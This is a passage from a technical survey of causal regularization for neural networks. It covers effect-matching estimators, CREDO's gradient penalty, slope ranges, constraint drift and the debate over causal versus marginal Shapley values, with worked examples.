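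The usual weight $\alpha$ is $1/p(r)$ for texts with the word and $-1/(1 - p(r))$ for texts without it, where $p(r)$ is the probability that the word appears in such a text. Texts that break the correlation get the most weight. If "kill" appears in one in 100 texts about picnics, a picnic text that contains it gets a weight of 100. But if a model wrongly estimates that probability as one in 200, the weight doubles, so the effect estimates are unstable.

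Bansal and Sharma instead train a network to output the weights directly, by minimising the average of

$$\alpha(r, t)^2 - 2\big[\alpha(r, 1) - \alpha(r, 0)\big]$$

For a given $r$, the part of this average that involves $\alpha(r, 1)$ is $p\,\alpha(r,1)^2 - 2\alpha(r,1)$, which is smallest when $\alpha(r,1) = 1/p$. The ideal weights are therefore the same as before, but the method never divides by an estimated probability. The method is called the Riesz estimator, after the theorem that guarantees such weights exist.

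The method assumes that annotators see only the text. The writer's intentions may influence both the word and the rest of the text, but under this assumption they can affect the label only through the text, so adjusting for the rest of the text removes the confounding. The method also assumes positivity, which often nearly fails because many words almost never appear in certain kinds of text.

To test the estimators, Bansal and Sharma added an artificial word to online comments and changed the toxicity labels so that the word had a known effect on them. In the hardest setting, the true effect was 0.50 and very few comments broke the correlation. With the language model BERT, the average error was 0.20 for the simple estimate, 0.47 for the version that uses probabilities and 0.01 for the Riesz estimator. With DistilBERT, a smaller model, the errors were 0.17, 0.62 and 0.16, so the Riesz estimator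 was barely more accurate than the simple estimate.

They then trained classifiers on extra copies of the texts, with the word added or removed and the labels adjusted according to the estimated effect. The table below shows the results for BERT on film reviews. The last column averages accuracy over four groups: positive reviews with and without a high rating, and negative reviews with and without one.

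| Training | Overall accuracy | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 56.3% |
| Estimated effect as target | 89.4% | 63.4% |
| Zero effect as target | 89.3% | 68.0% |
| Rating deleted from the text | 78.7% | 76.8% |

Training with either the estimated effect or zero as the target improved on ordinary training, but zero did better than the estimate across groups and about as well overall. On comments containing "kill", the estimated effect beat zero on both measures, though by less than one percentage point. The case for estimating the effect instead of assuming it is zero is therefore plausible but not yet strong.

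The estimator also measures an effect on the labels, which may differ from the effect on what they are supposed to represent. In the toxicity data, the word "gay" had an estimated effect of 22.3 points and "racist" had one of 14.6, while "guys" had almost none. Bansal and Sharma interpret the result for "gay" as a sign of annotator bias. A classifier trained to match that estimate would preserve the bias.

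### When the estimates are wrong

*Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) applies the same idea to attributes such as the rotation of an image or the race of a tweet's author. Its method, AutoACER, estimates each attribute's effect on the label. It then penalises the classifier if changing the attribute does not change the prediction by that amount.

Researchers have proved that the data determine the effect in two situations. In the first, the label depends only on the text or image, and researchers can produce versions of that text or image with the attribute changed. In the second, the data include every attribute that affects the label. If an unrecorded attribute affects the label, the data may not determine the effect, however many examples they contain.

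The error can be large. In their synthetic text data, one attribute had no effect on the label but was correlated with a confounder. When the two matched in 99% of cases, the Riesz estimator gave an effect of 0.15 with the confounder recorded and 0.70 without it. Estimates can be wrong even when the theory guarantees an answer. For real tweets, Kumar and colleagues expected race to have no effect on sentiment, but they estimated an effect of 0.37 at the strongest correlation.

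They argue that such errors are tolerable because only the ranking has to be right. Their theorem covers a linear classifier whose features separate neatly into causal and spurious ones, with a penalty on each weight inversely proportional to its feature's estimated effect. Training then favors a classifier that ignores the spurious features if the estimates for the causal features are larger than those for the spurious ones by a certain factor.

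However, the full method uses a different penalty. Shrinking a weight in proportion to $1/0.70$ moves it towards zero, whereas the full method trains the classifier to match the estimate of 0.70, which encourages it to keep a large effect that should not exist. In the experiments, AutoACER still reduced reliance on the spurious attribute more than ordinary training did, possibly because ordinary training learned an even larger effect.

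Youssef, Doehner and Beyerer, in *Regression via Causally Informed Neural Networks*, use estimated effects in a way that is harder to justify. Their method assumes a known causal graph and uses it to estimate a treatment effect $\tau$. It also calculates inverse probability weights, which are larger for cases whose treatment was unusual given their characteristics. The network receives these weights as an extra input, which does not rebalance the data as the usual practice of weighting each case would.

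The penalty is $(\hat{Y} - \tau)^2 + (\tau - \beta)^2$, where $\beta$ is a second estimate of the effect, made after adding a random variable to the data. The second term does not depend on the network, so it cannot influence training. The first term compares the effect $\tau$ with the prediction itself instead of with a change in the prediction. In the four-variable example, the effect of $X$ is 2 and the average of $Y$ is 12, so this term would pull correct predictions of 12 down towards 2.

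The penalty has a weight of only 0.01, so it does little damage. The method had lower error than the same network without causal information on all three datasets, such as 1.70 versus 2.52 on an infant health benchmark. But Youssef and colleagues did not measure the learned effects, and the improvement could come from the extra input or from mild shrinkage of the predictions.

### Asking effects to agree

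*Contrastive ACE* compares causal effects between images instead of setting a target value for them. It assumes that the causes of a label work the same way in every domain, such as photographs and cartoons. An encoder turns each image into a list of features, and a classifier predicts the label from them. For each image, the method calculates the average causal effect of every feature on the classifier's output. It penalises the network unless these effects are closer to those of a random image of the same class than to those of a random image of another class, by a margin of 0.05. It does not need domain labels.

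Estimates of an effect can agree and still be wrong. For example, if every hospital in a dataset sends asthmatic patients to intensive care, asthma will appear protective in all of them.

It is also doubtful that the method compares causal mechanisms. All the images go through the same classifier, which is linear in these experiments. If the effects are measured on its scores, the effect of feature $j$ is $w_j(z_j - \text{baseline})$, where $w_j$ is the feature's weight and $z_j$ is its value. The effects for two images therefore differ by $w_j$ times the difference in their values of that feature. So the penalty mostly pulls together the features of images in the same class, which other contrastive methods do without referring to causes.

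The gains over ordinary training were small. Accuracy on domains left out of training rose from 98.1% to 98.5% on rotated digits, from 77.8% to 78.1% on photographs from four collections, and from 87.2% to 87.3% on a mix of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the researchers selected the models using validation data from the test domain.

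### Priors from language models

Language models have learned from much of what experts have written, so they are an easy source of priors. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) examines their use in regressions on small samples. The language model receives a description of the dataset but not the data, and gives a best guess and a margin of uncertainty for each coefficient. Comparing these priors with ones elicited using uninformative input names and descriptions shows how much of any benefit comes from knowledge of the subject. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) instead proposes extracting priors without having the model write an answer.

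A language model prompted for regression coefficients can answer correctly without giving the causal effects. If we rescale $X$ and $Y$ in the four-variable example to have a standard deviation of 1, the correct coefficient in a regression on $X$ alone is 0.97, while the true effect of $X$ is 0.73, because the regression is confounded.

The signs may be unreliable too. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) reports that language models trained on simulated worlds learned to assume that effects are positive. Retraining with randomly chosen signs removed this assumption for problems like those in training, but on unfamiliar problems the models still tended to answer "positive" when they failed to use the evidence. Large commercial models may not share this bias, but if they do, a negative sign from one is better evidence than a positive sign. A good test would be to ask a model for the signs of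 effects that randomised trials measured after its training data ended.

A language model can follow a prior more easily than it can supply a correct one. In *Talking Trees* (2025), GPT-5 built decision trees that almost perfectly respected the monotonic directions in its prompt, but the researchers had chosen those directions. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) uses a language model more cautiously, to predict the outcomes of people in a randomised trial. It warns that plugging these predictions directly into an effect estimate can bias the estimate. Its method is designed to use them to make the estimate more precise without adding bias, so the evidence for the effect still comes from the trial.

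## Training with a penalty on the network's gradients

CREDO, introduced in *Causal Regularization Using Domain Priors* (2021), trains a network to learn a target effect by adding a penalty to the usual loss. At each training case, the penalty compares the slope of the network's prediction with the slope of the prior.

Kancheti and colleagues give three reasons for comparing slopes instead of effects. First, experts often know the shape of an effect without knowing its level. In the four-variable example, an expert might know that each unit of $X$ adds 2 to $Y$, but not what $Y$ is when $X$ is 4. Second, slopes remove the need to choose a baseline, because the baseline only adds a constant, which disappears on differentiation. Third, the average prediction under an intervention has no closed formula, so calculating it during training would require running the network on many rows for each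 value of the input, whereas the gradient at one case takes a single backward pass.

The argument that a gradient penalty takes little computation is the weakest, because another method also takes little. Researchers could change the input from one value to another in each case and compare the change in the prediction with the change in the prior, which takes two runs of the network. Bansal and Sharma, and Kumar and colleagues, match effects in roughly this way.

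Comparing changes is also safer for yes-or-no inputs. Suppose asthma is coded as 0 or 1, and the prior is that having it adds 1 to a risk score. A network with a slope of 1 at both values incurs no gradient penalty, but its score can fall by any amount between them, so asthma may still lower the predicted risk.

### From the average effect to the gradient

Let $t$ be the value of the input that has a prior, $M$ its mediators and $O$ all the other inputs. The network's average controlled direct effect, relative to a baseline $t^*$, is

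$$ACDE_t = E_{M,O}\big[f(t, M, O)\big] - E_{M,O}\big[f(t^*, M, O)\big]$$

This formula is correct (Proposition 4.1). The effect is defined using interventions on all the inputs and an average over the noise, but neither changes the result, because the inputs completely determine the prediction and nothing confounds the two. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect by running the network on the training rows at $t$ and at $t^*$ and averaging the differences.

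Proposition 4.2 connects this effect to the gradient. The proof has two steps:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} ACDE_t = \frac{\partial}{\partial t} E_{M,O}\big[f(t, M, O)\big] = E_{M,O}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial t}(t, M, O)\right]$$

The first step drops the baseline term, which does not depend on $t$. The second swaps the derivative and the average, just as the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. For example, if $f(a, b) = ab$ and $b$ averages 5, the average effect of $a$ has slope 5, and the gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$, which also averages 5.

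Kancheti and colleagues state the proposition for derivatives of any order. Second derivatives would be useful because an expert could specify diminishing returns as a negative second derivative, without supplying a formula. But their networks use ReLU units, which make them piecewise linear, as *Time Series Causal Discovery via Context-Conditioned and Causality-Augmented Pretraining* (2026) notes, so they have no useful second derivatives to match.

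The proposition also fails for these networks beyond the first derivative. For example, let $f = \max(0, t + b)$, where $b$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The second derivative of $f$ is zero on both sides of the kink, but averaging over $b$ smooths out the kink and gives a curve whose second derivative is about 0.4 at $t = 0$. This does not invalidate CREDO, which uses only first derivatives.

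ReLU units make curved priors harder to learn. The slope of a ReLU network changes only at its kinks, so it can match a curved prior's changing slope only in steps. A small change to a unit's bias moves a kink but usually leaves the slope at every training case unchanged, so the penalty gives no information about where the kinks should go. Smooth units such as softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, avoid this problem.

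### The penalty

For a network with $C$ outputs and $d$ inputs, let $J^j$ be the Jacobian at training case $j$, which is the $C \times d$ table of all the outputs' slopes with respect to all the inputs. A second table of the same size, $B$, contains 1 wherever there is a prior and 0 elsewhere. (Kancheti and colleagues call this mask $M$, but $M$ stands for mediators here.) A third, $\delta G^j$, contains the slopes of the priors at that case. The penalty is

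$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max\big\{0,\; \lVert J^j \odot B - \delta G^j \rVert_1 - \epsilon\big\}$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, so the mask removes every slope that has no prior. The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the remaining gaps, and $\epsilon$ is the margin of error allowed without penalty.

Suppose a network predicts $Y$ from $X$, $Z$ and $W$ in the four-variable example. The priors are slopes of 2 for $X$ and 1 for $Z$, there is no prior for $W$, and the margin is 0.1. At one case, the network's slopes are 2.5, 0.8 and 0.7:

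| | $X$ | $Z$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's slope | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slope after masking | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Prior's slope | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gap | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |

The absolute gaps add up to 0.7, so this case contributes 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the average. The slope on $W$ is also wrong, since the true direct effect is 1, but the penalty does not depend on it. All the priors share one margin, so a margin that suits a single prior will be strict when there are ten.

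Training minimises the ordinary loss plus $\lambda_1 R$, where the weight $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of the penalty. Its effect is easy to calculate for a linear network that predicts $Y$ from $X$ alone. Ordinary training gives a slope of 2.67 because of confounding. With a prior of 2 and no margin, training instead minimises

$$2.25\left(b - \tfrac{8}{3}\right)^2 + \lambda_1\,|b - 2|$$

plus a constant. The best slope $b$ falls steadily as $\lambda_1$ rises. It is 2.33 at $\lambda_1 = 1.5$, and it is exactly 2 at $\lambda_1 = 3$ and above. If the penalty squared the gap, the slope would still be about 2.29 at $\lambda_1 = 3$ and would never quite reach 2. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, describe the same difference for penalties in general.

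The threshold of 3 depends on the units of $Y$ and on how strongly the data favour the wrong slope, so researchers have to tune the weight for each problem. Kancheti and colleagues used weights between 1.0 and 1.5 on simulated grape-yield data.

### Natural direct and total effects

CREDO has two more versions, one for priors about natural direct effects and one for priors about total effects. The natural direct effect keeps each case's mediators at the values they would have had under the baseline, so CREDO evaluates the gradient at those values instead of the observed ones.

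In one case from the four-variable example, $W = 1$, $Z = 3$ and $X = 4$, and the baseline is $W = 0$. From the equations, the noise must be 5 in $Z$ and 2.5 in $X$. With the same noise and $W = 0$, $Z$ and $X$ would both have been 5. CREDO therefore takes the gradient with respect to $W$ at $W = 1$, $Z = 5$ and $X = 5$.

For the function $2x + z + w$, the slope on $W$ is 1 at either point. The choice of point matters when the effect depends on the mediators, as in the imagined weight-loss trial. There, the drug lowers body mass index by 1 without exercise and by 2 with it, and it raises the share of people who exercise from 20% to 60%. If a random half of the people in the training data took the drug, 40% of everyone in the data exercises, and the average slope at the observed values is 1.4. At the baseline values it is 1.2, which is the natural direct effect.

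For a total effect, CREDO matches the total derivative, which adds the effects that pass through the mediators:

$$\frac{d\hat{Y}}{dt} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial t} + \sum_l \frac{\partial f}{\partial m_l}\,\frac{dm_l}{dt}$$

The partial derivatives of $f$ come from the network, and the derivatives of the mediators come from the causal model. For $W$ in the four-variable example, the mediators are $Z$ and $X$. Raising $W$ by one lowers $Z$ by 2, which in turn lowers $X$ by 1. A network that has learned $2x + z + w$ therefore has a total derivative of

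$$1 + 1 \times (-2) + 2 \times (-1) = -3$$

which is the correct total effect. The derivative of $X$ has to include its response to $Z$. The equation for $X$ does not mention $W$, so someone who used only its partial derivative would put zero in the last term and get −1.

This network now matches a prior of −3, but the prior restricts only the sum. A network with a slope of −3 on $X$ and zero on $Z$ and $W$ also has a total derivative of −3. Only the prediction error determines how the effect is divided among the inputs, and confounding can distort that division.

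Errors in the mediators' equations also affect training. Suppose the researchers believe that raising $W$ by one lowers $Z$ by 1, when it actually lowers $Z$ by 2. They would then calculate a total derivative of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the correct network. If they impose the correct prior of −3, CREDO pushes the network's slopes away from their true values.

The three versions have different requirements:

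| Effect | What CREDO matches | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct | The gradient at the observed inputs | Positivity |
| Natural direct | The gradient with mediators at their baseline values | Positivity; the mediators and their equations; no hidden confounding between the input and its mediators |
| Total | The total derivative | The same as for the natural direct effect |

Kancheti and colleagues had no true causal graph for any of their eight real datasets, so they could compute only the controlled direct effect on them. If the input has no mediators, the controlled and natural direct effects are the same, so the simplest version is enough.

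### When the effect differs between people

The propositions concern an average over cases, but the penalty applies to each case separately. Matching the prior's slope everywhere is enough to get the average right, but it is not necessary. In the weight-loss example, a network whose slope is 1 for 80% of people and 2 for the rest has the correct average slope of 1.2. With no margin, CREDO gives this correct network a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The penalty reaches zero only if the network predicts the same effect for everyone.

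This follows from the form of the priors, which Kancheti and colleagues write only in terms of the input and the outcome. If $\partial f/\partial t$ equals the prior's slope $g'(t)$ everywhere, then $f - g$ does not change with $t$, so

$$f(t, m, o) = g(t) + h(m, o)$$

for some function $h$. All interactions between $t$ and the other inputs are gone. A wider margin would allow some back, but it also lets in errors. A margin of 0.8 removes the penalty in the example, but a network that predicts an effect of 0.4 for everyone would then pass too.

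The damage is worst when large effects in opposite directions average to zero, as with the earlier example $a(b - 5)$, a drug that helps some patients and harms others. If a trial finds no average effect and researchers impose a zero-effect prior, the network has to ignore the drug completely.

For classifiers, Kancheti and colleagues apply the penalty to the scores that the network turns into probabilities. The effect on a probability can then still vary between people, because the same change in score moves a probability of 50% more than one of 95%. With two classes, the difference between the scores is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. A constant slope on the log-odds creates another problem, because it means the same odds ratio for everyone, and that usually differs from the odds ratio in the whole population.

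For example, suppose half of all patients have a 10% chance of recovery and half have a 90% chance, and a drug multiplies everyone's odds by 4. The chances rise to about 31% and 97%. Average recovery rises from 50% to 64%, so the population's odds rise from 1 to only 1.78, and a trial that simply compares the treated and untreated groups would give that odds ratio. Using its logarithm, 0.58, as the prior's slope would be a serious mistake, because the correct slope is the logarithm of 4, or 1.39.

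*Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) can avoid both problems. It constrains the model so that its predictions imply the known odds ratio for the whole population, but lets the effect vary from person to person. With $d$ types of patient, this model needs $2d$ parameters. A variant with the same constraint assumes that everyone has the same odds ratio. It needs only $d + 1$ parameters and may estimate effects more precisely if the assumption is true. When the prior comes from a trial, constraining the average seems better than CREDO's approach, because the trial measured the average.

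An average constraint is too weak, however, when the effect should have the same sign for everyone. In *Interventional Flow Matching*, Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri (2026) forecast blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. People often take insulin when their glucose is already rising, so a model can learn that insulin raises it. They penalise each time step separately, because if they penalised the sum of the responses over time, large correct responses could offset a brief response in the wrong direction.

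### Ranges instead of exact slopes

Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues also replace the exact target with a range. Let $E$ be the slope of the model's output with respect to insulin or carbohydrates, converted to units of glucose, and let $\ell$ and $u$ be the lowest and highest plausible values. The penalty is

$$\max(0,\; \ell - E) + \max(0,\; E - u)$$

The range for insulin is entirely negative and the range for carbohydrates is entirely positive. Both ranges exclude zero, so the penalty also applies to a model whose output does not depend on one of these treatments.

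With a single prior, this is CREDO with a margin. A range of 1.5 to 2.5 gives the same penalty as a target of 2 with a margin of 0.5. In practice, each input has its own range instead of sharing one margin, and an expert may find it easier to give a range than a curve. Using ranges also avoids searching for the curve's parameters on validation data, which may be confounded.

A penalty that allows a range of slopes can move a slope outside the range only to its nearest edge. In the network that receives only $X$, the slope that best fits the data is 2.67, so a strong penalty with the range 1.5 to 2.5 gives a slope of 2.5. This is closer to the true slope, which is 2.

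The glucose model forecasts by starting from random noise and moving it in small steps towards a plausible glucose value. The penalty acts on the speed of this movement rather than on the final forecast, so Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues note that the ranges do not limit the total response to a dose. They report that, on simulated patients, the model responded in the right direction to both insulin and carbohydrates and had the best balance between forecasting error and correct responses. Simulated patients are a sensible first test because the true responses are known, but real records contain more confounding than a simulator does.

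### Slopes between the training cases

Even a penalty of zero does not guarantee the right average effect, because CREDO checks the slopes only at the training cases. The function $f_2$ from the discussion of unrealistic inputs shows how large the error can be:

$$f_2 = 2x + z + w + 10\max(0,\; z + 2w - 8)$$

Suppose the prior for $W$ is its true direct slope, 1. The extra unit is active so rarely that a training set of a few thousand rows will usually give a penalty of exactly zero. But at $W = 2$, the unit is active for half of the whole population's values of $Z$, so the slope of the average effect there is 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11.

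The variables in this example satisfy positivity, since normal noise can produce any combination of values, but a finite sample contains too few of the rare combinations. One remedy is to calculate the penalty at extra points, such as the $W$ of one row combined with the $X$ and $Z$ of another. These points need no outcomes, because the penalty uses only the network and the prior. The expert must be confident that the prior also holds for unusual combinations.

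Wiedemann and colleagues already enforce their constraints on a separate grid, and they show that a network can violate a constraint between grid points even when it has only one input. They trained a network with sine-wave units, which can oscillate rapidly, to fit an increasing function. The penalty on negative slopes fell to zero on the grid, but the network's output still decreased in places between grid points.

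Wiedemann and colleagues also found a problem they call constraint drift. A penalty on violations has no effect while the network satisfies the constraint, so later training steps can make the slope violate it again, and the penalty corrects the violation only after it has appeared. CREDO with no margin is less prone to drift because it penalizes any gap from the target, but using a margin or range brings the problem back.

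Their solution is to train a second network, $s$, whose output is always positive. The penalty is half the average squared difference between the first network's slope and $s$. As the slope gets closer to $s$, it becomes positive too. The second network is deliberately too simple to match the slope exactly, so some difference usually remains and the penalty continues to constrain the slope.

They tested this on 100 noisy observations from a curve that rises except for a slight dip in the middle. The network had to be increasing everywhere. They repeated training 100 times with each method and checked the slope at 10,000 points:

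| Training | Runs with no violations | Share of points in violation | Average training error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 24% | 0.078 | 22.8 s |
| Penalty on negative slopes | 2 | 0.6% | 0.092 | 32.4 s |
| Second network | 100 | 0 | 0.096 | 44.7 s |
| Network that can only increase | 100 | 0 | 0.085 | 27.6 s |

The second network prevented all violations, but those left by the ordinary penalty were tiny. The worst negative slope averaged about 0.0003 with that penalty, compared with 1.2 for ordinary training. Violations that small matter in option pricing, an application Wiedemann and colleagues have in mind, because a slight inconsistency between prices can allow a riskless profit. They hardly matter for a prior about calories and body mass, which is only approximate. The network that can only increase was the best choice in this test, since it also had no violations,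 fitted the data better and trained faster. The second network's advantage is that it can handle constraints for which nobody knows a suitable architecture.

### Zero slopes when the causal graph is uncertain

For a zero-effect prior, the penalty is the size of the slope, as in earlier methods that penalise explanations. Recent work often gets these priors from algorithms that infer causal graphs from data. *Adaptive-CaRe* (Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the Fast Causal Inference algorithm, which allows for hidden confounders, and then penalises the absolute value of each excluded input multiplied by its slope.

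This could repair the network that received $S$, a consequence of $Y$, as an input. Forcing the slope on $S$ to zero restores the correct slopes of 2, 1 and 1 on the other inputs. Bhasker and colleagues include a similar variable in their synthetic data, along with one that predicts the outcome during training but becomes noise in the test. They report that they found robust predictors with the penalty and that accuracy remained competitive.

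The method has weaknesses as a way of correcting causal effects. The penalty multiplies an input's slope by its value, so it depends on where the input's scale starts, and an input with the value 0 incurs no penalty however steep its slope is. The penalty also either applies to an input or does not, so it cannot correct the sign or size of an effect. If the algorithm keeps asthma as a predictor, asthma can still appear protective. The algorithm's list also includes, by design, inputs that only share a hidden cause with the outcome, because they help prediction.

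*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) analyses more gradual penalties in linear models, where each input's slope is its weight. One divides each weight by the probability that the input is a cause, and another divides it by the size of the input's estimated effect. Both then penalise the squares of the results. Weights shrink the most for inputs with little evidence of an effect, but they also shrink for inputs with genuine effects. In the four-variable network with all three inputs, suppose the second penalty is applied to $X$ alone, with an overall strength of 1 and the correct effect estimate of 2. The slope for $X$ would fall from 2 to 1.6.

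*Physics constraints and response validation in discrete-time reduced-order modeling* (2026) deals with graphs that wrongly leave out a real cause. It penalises the squared slope of every supposedly non-causal input, but only up to a cap $\gamma$:

$$\lambda \min\left(\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,\; \gamma\right)$$

The penalty is constant above the cap, so it no longer pulls the slope towards zero. Suppose a graph wrongly excludes $X$ from the causes of $Y$, and the cap is 1. A network that has already learned the slope of 2 on $X$ can keep it, while the penalty still shrinks a spurious slope of 0.5 on $S$.

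The timing of the penalty could matter, though. Networks usually start with small slopes, which lie below the cap. With $\lambda = 2$, gradual training from a slope of zero on $X$ settles at 2/3, even though the total loss would be lower at a slope of 2. Adding the penalty after a period of ordinary training would avoid this, but a strong spurious slope would then remain too. The cap works best when real effects are strong and spurious ones are weak.

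### Training time

A penalty on slopes makes each training step slower because the software has to calculate the slopes with respect to the inputs, then work out how every weight in the network affects those slopes. *DREG* (2026) describes the overhead of this double backpropagation as significant. In Wiedemann and colleagues' test, the penalty on negative slopes made training take 42% longer, partly because they calculated it at 200 grid points when there were only 100 observations.

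Searching for the prior's parameters can take far more compute than the penalty itself, because trying 10 to 20 slopes means training 10 to 20 networks. The penalty's compute also grows with the number of outputs, since each row of the Jacobian normally needs its own backward pass. A classifier with 1,000 classes and a prior for each one would need 1,000 passes per step.

The number of cases is less of a problem. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues add up the outputs for a whole batch and differentiate the sum once. Because each output depends only on its own case's inputs, this gives a separate slope for each case.

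When the prior is that an input has no effect, a method that does not calculate slopes can enforce it with less computation. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) puts a gate on each input and penalises the gates directly. Closing a gate removes the input's influence, so its slope is zero everywhere, including between the training cases. A gate cannot impose a specific nonzero slope, such as 2, so other priors still need a penalty on the gradient or a different architecture.

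## Effects that pass through other inputs

Suppose a network predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job. In reality, status affects education, and education affects income. An ordinary network has no links between its inputs, so changing the status input does not change the education input. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues use this example in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* and argue that status should have no direct effect on predicted income but may have an indirect effect through education and job.

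Whether an explanation should count effects that pass through other inputs depends on what someone would change. If a clerk corrects the status field on a form, only that input changes. But a child who grows up in a richer family will probably also get more schooling, and the network's prediction will reflect both the family's income and the schooling. A long dispute about Shapley values, a popular way to explain single predictions, comes from the same ambiguity.

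### The dispute over Shapley values

A Shapley value is an input's share of the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. To calculate the shares, we reveal the inputs' values one at a time, note how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and average the changes over all possible orders. The shares always add up to the whole gap. The dispute is about what to do with the inputs that we have not yet revealed. Let $S$ be the set of revealed inputs, with values $x_S$, and $\bar S$ the rest. The expected prediction $v(S)$ then has three versions:

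| Version | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| Marginal | $E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, with $X_{\bar S}$ drawn as if we knew nothing about $x_S$ |
| Conditional | $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ |
| Causal | $E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, using the world's causal graph |

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced the software package SHAP in 2017, proposed the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the marginal version is the correct one. The paper distinguishes a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. Changing one of those numbers does not affect the others, so the unrevealed inputs should come from their marginal distribution. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out that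 this version also requires no knowledge of how the real features affect one another.

In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues deliberately drop the separation between features and inputs. They object that marginal Shapley values show only direct effects and therefore omit root causes whose influence passes through other inputs.

An example from Janzing and colleagues shows how far apart the answers can be. Two coins, $X_1$ and $X_2$, always land the same way, and the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Both coins show 1, so the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½. Now suppose that $X_2$ causes $X_1$:

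| Version | $v$ (nothing) | $v(X_1)$ | $v(X_2)$ | $v$ (both) | Share of $X_1$ | Share of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Causal | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

The marginal version assigns $X_2$ zero because the model does not use it. In the causal version, setting $X_2$ to 1 also makes $X_1$ equal 1, which raises the expected prediction by ½ if we reveal $X_2$ first. If we reveal $X_1$ first, $X_2$ adds nothing, so its average contribution over the two orders is ¼.

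The conditional version also gives $X_2$ a quarter, but it does so whichever coin causes the other. The causal version gives $X_2$ zero if $X_1$ causes $X_2$ or if something else causes both. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives a similar example with a chain of three variables, in which a model predicts the middle one from its cause and its consequence. The consequence gets a share of about 0.19 under conditioning, because its value is evidence about the cause, and 0.125 under intervention.

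Janzing and colleagues object that an input the model ignores can get a nonzero share. This is a good objection if the purpose is to find out what the program does, for instance when debugging it. It does not refute Heskes and colleagues, who want to know how the prediction depends on things in the world. In the coin example, the program does not use $X_2$, but the prediction would change if someone turned over $X_2$.

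Heskes and colleagues illustrate the second question with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values explain the two predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December, and causal Shapley values reflect this by attributing part of each prediction to the season.

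Reviewers disagreed about the paper. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that published it, asked why it makes sense to intervene on the revealed inputs when SHAP only simulates how a model behaves without the other inputs. In NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), the meta-reviewer asked for complex cases in which giving all the credit to the root cause would be wrong.

### Shares of a prediction are not effects

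Even a causal Shapley value is not the effect of an input. In the coin example, setting $X_2$ to 1 raises the expected prediction by ½, but the causal Shapley value of $X_2$ is only ¼. Reddy and colleagues explain that the two differ because an average causal effect is measured by intervening on one input, while a Shapley value also averages over orders in which other inputs are already fixed.

In the four-variable example, suppose a network has learned $2x + z + w$ and receives the input $W = 1$, $Z = 2$ and $X = 3$. All the noise is at its mean, so $W$ alone determines $Z$ and $X$. The prediction is 9, which is 3 below the average of 12.

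| Shapley value | $W$ | $Z$ | $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Causal, all orders | −0.67 | −1.67 | −0.67 |
| Causal, causes before their effects | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to −3. The marginal values match the direct effects. Only the last row, which always reveals $W$ first, gives $W$ its total effect of −3. Heskes and colleagues think this "asymmetric" version may be preferable when the causes have a clear order in time, but they show that it is unstable. For example, suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a credit of ¼. If the first input is then declared to precede the second, with a causal link of zero strength, the credits change to 0 and ½.

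Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that dividing a prediction among its inputs is a separate task from estimating average effects. Suppose that, on average, each point of body mass index adds 1 percentage point to the predicted risk of a heart attack and each lost hour of sleep adds 2. Five more points of body mass index and two fewer hours of sleep should then add 9 percentage points, but for a particular person the two changes may reinforce each other and add 11. An attribution method has to divide those 11 percentage points between the two inputs.

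Their method, DAG-SHAP, assigns credit to the arrows in the causal graph, then adds up the credit for each input's outgoing arrows. In their example, $X_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise that is also uniform between 0 and 1, and the output is the larger of the two inputs. When $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$, they report causal Shapley values of 0.75 for $X_1$ and 1.25 for $X_2$, while DAG-SHAP gives 1.5 and 0.5. They conclude that causal Shapley values credit $X_2$ for the part of its value that comes from $X_1$.

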